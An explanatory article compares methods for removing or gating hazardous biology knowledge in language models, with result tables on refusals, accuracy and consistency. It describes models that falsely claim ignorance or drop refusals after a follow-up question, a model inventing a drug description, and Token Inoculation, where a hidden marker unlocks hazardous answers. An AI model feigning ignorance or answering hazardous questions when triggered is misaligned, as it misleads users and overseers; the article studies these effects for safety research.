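The case for refusal is stronger if it rests on honesty. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines honest unlearning as forgetting the target while consistently admitting the gap and staying useful and honest about everything else. By this standard, a model is dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the removed knowledge, invents a substitute, or says it doesn't know but changes its answer when asked again. The paper's example is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After RMU, the model made up a description of the drug, which could mislead a patient. After negative preference optimisation, it repeated meaningless tokens, which are less likely to mislead anyone.

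This standard conflicts with ordinary knowledge editing. An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris succeeds when the model states the falsehood confidently. Using the same edit to remove the fact that the tower is in Seattle would be dishonest.

Wrong answers about hazardous subjects can still contain dangerous details. Lee and colleagues had three language models check each answer for specific practical information that might help someone cause biological harm, and flagged the answer if any of the three found some. They flagged 45% of the original model's answers, 14% after RMU and 17% after negative preference optimisation. Only 2.5% of the answers after negative preference optimisation were correct, so most of the flagged ones were wrong, and some of their details may therefore be useless to an attacker. The three models saw no reference answer and assessed what kind of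 information was present, without testing whether it would work.

### How refusals change the scores

Lee and colleagues propose Token Inoculation, which keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and controls when it appears. During further training on the WMDP biology papers, they put a special marker before the sentences that an automatic scoring method rated most hazardous. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. In normal use, the company running the model leaves the marker out. Lee and colleagues mainly compare this method with ordinary refusal training, which uses the same refusals but not the marked answers.

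These are results for Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP biology. The last column is the number of correct free-text answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't refuse.

| Method | Multiple choice, correct | Free text, correct | Free text, refused | Free text, wrong | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 43% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 8% |
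| Negative preference optimisation | 44.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 3% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 37% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 44% |

The last column suggests that RMU removes more than Token Inoculation, even though Token Inoculation leaves fewer correct free-text answers. When the Token Inoculation model answers, it is right about as often as the original, whereas the RMU model is right only 8% of the time. These figures show why refusals need their own column, but they are only a rough guide, because the questions the Token Inoculation model answers may be easier than average and the free-text versions of the two refusal methods came from separate training runs.

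Refusals distort the multiple-choice results too. Lee and colleagues let the model write a response and checked it for a refusal before looking for an answer letter, so every refusal lowered accuracy. This explains how refusal training could score 1.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In normal use, the Token Inoculation model refused 86% of the multiple-choice questions and answered 10% correctly. With the marker present, it answered 80% correctly, slightly more than the original model. The 69-point drop in accuracy in normal use therefore involved no measurable loss of knowledge.

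Tests that compare only the scores of the answer letters don't let the model refuse. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology was 71.1% before refusal training and 70.7% after, but the trained model refused 15% of the questions in free text. The measured effect of refusal training therefore depends on how the test is scored.

The choice of output also affects scores on harmless questions. On MMLU virology without answer options, the original model answered 34.3% of questions correctly, the RMU model 24.7% and the Token Inoculation model 29.5%. The two unlearned models differ by only eight questions out of 166, but the Token Inoculation model refused 30% of the questions, while the RMU model refused none. A locality score would count almost all of those refusals as changed answers, even when the original model's answer was wrong.

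### Whether "I don't know" is true

Multiple-choice results remain hard to trust even when "I don't know" is added as a fifth option, as in *Leak@k*. Gu and colleagues ran a control that kept the fifth option but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. After negative preference optimisation, Llama-3-8B chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the weather sentence 71.1% of the time, so it was evidently choosing the option for its position, whatever the text said.

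They then shuffled the extra option among all five positions, using models based on Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Refusal training | 22.4% | 19.6% |

A model choosing at random would pick "I don't know" 20% of the time and the irrelevant sentence about the weather 20% of the time. Only the original model chose "I don't know" clearly more often than the weather sentence. The other models chose "I don't know" more often than the original did, but they chose the weather sentence nearly as often.

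In free text, Gu and colleagues tested whether a refusal survives a mild follow-up question. They also introduced ReVa, a second round of training for a model that RMU has already changed. Instead of using RMU's random direction, ReVa pushes activations for forget-set text towards those that appear when the model faces questions nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular stranger's brain. These are the refusal rates for Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology:

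| Method | Refuses at first | Still refuses after one follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa kept multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP fairly low, at about 31%, so its refusals accompany a real drop in the score. They are also more stable than those from refusal training, though the refusal rate fell from 64% to 25% by the fifth round of a longer conversation. The follow-up question is whether the model is really sure that it doesn't know, and "yes" counts as a consistent refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to everything would do well. Asking half the time whether the model does know the answer would reveal this bias.

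The refusal rate also counts "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" alike, though only the first claims ignorance. A Token Inoculation model that declines to discuss biological threats gives a truthful reply, but "I don't know" would be false because the model still has the knowledge. For a model that has lost the knowledge, "I don't know" is the more accurate reply.

The two papers differ on whether good refusals require removing the knowledge or keeping it. Gu and colleagues conclude that removal has to come first, because the refusal rate stayed at about 2% when they applied ReVa to Zephyr without first using RMU. Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs the hazardous knowledge to recognise which questions to refuse. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely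 to hazardous questions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This moderate correlation comes from one model and one method, so it doesn't show that a model without the knowledge must refuse indiscriminately. ReVa barely affected general knowledge questions, but Gu and colleagues did not report its refusals on harmless virology, where the two approaches would be most likely to differ.

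Who controls the weights may matter more than this disagreement. Lee and colleagues intend Token Inoculation only for models that a company runs on its own servers, because anyone with the weights can still access the knowledge. A developer who releases the weights needs to actually remove the knowledge, and Gu and colleagues did little to test whether ReVa's effects would survive further training.
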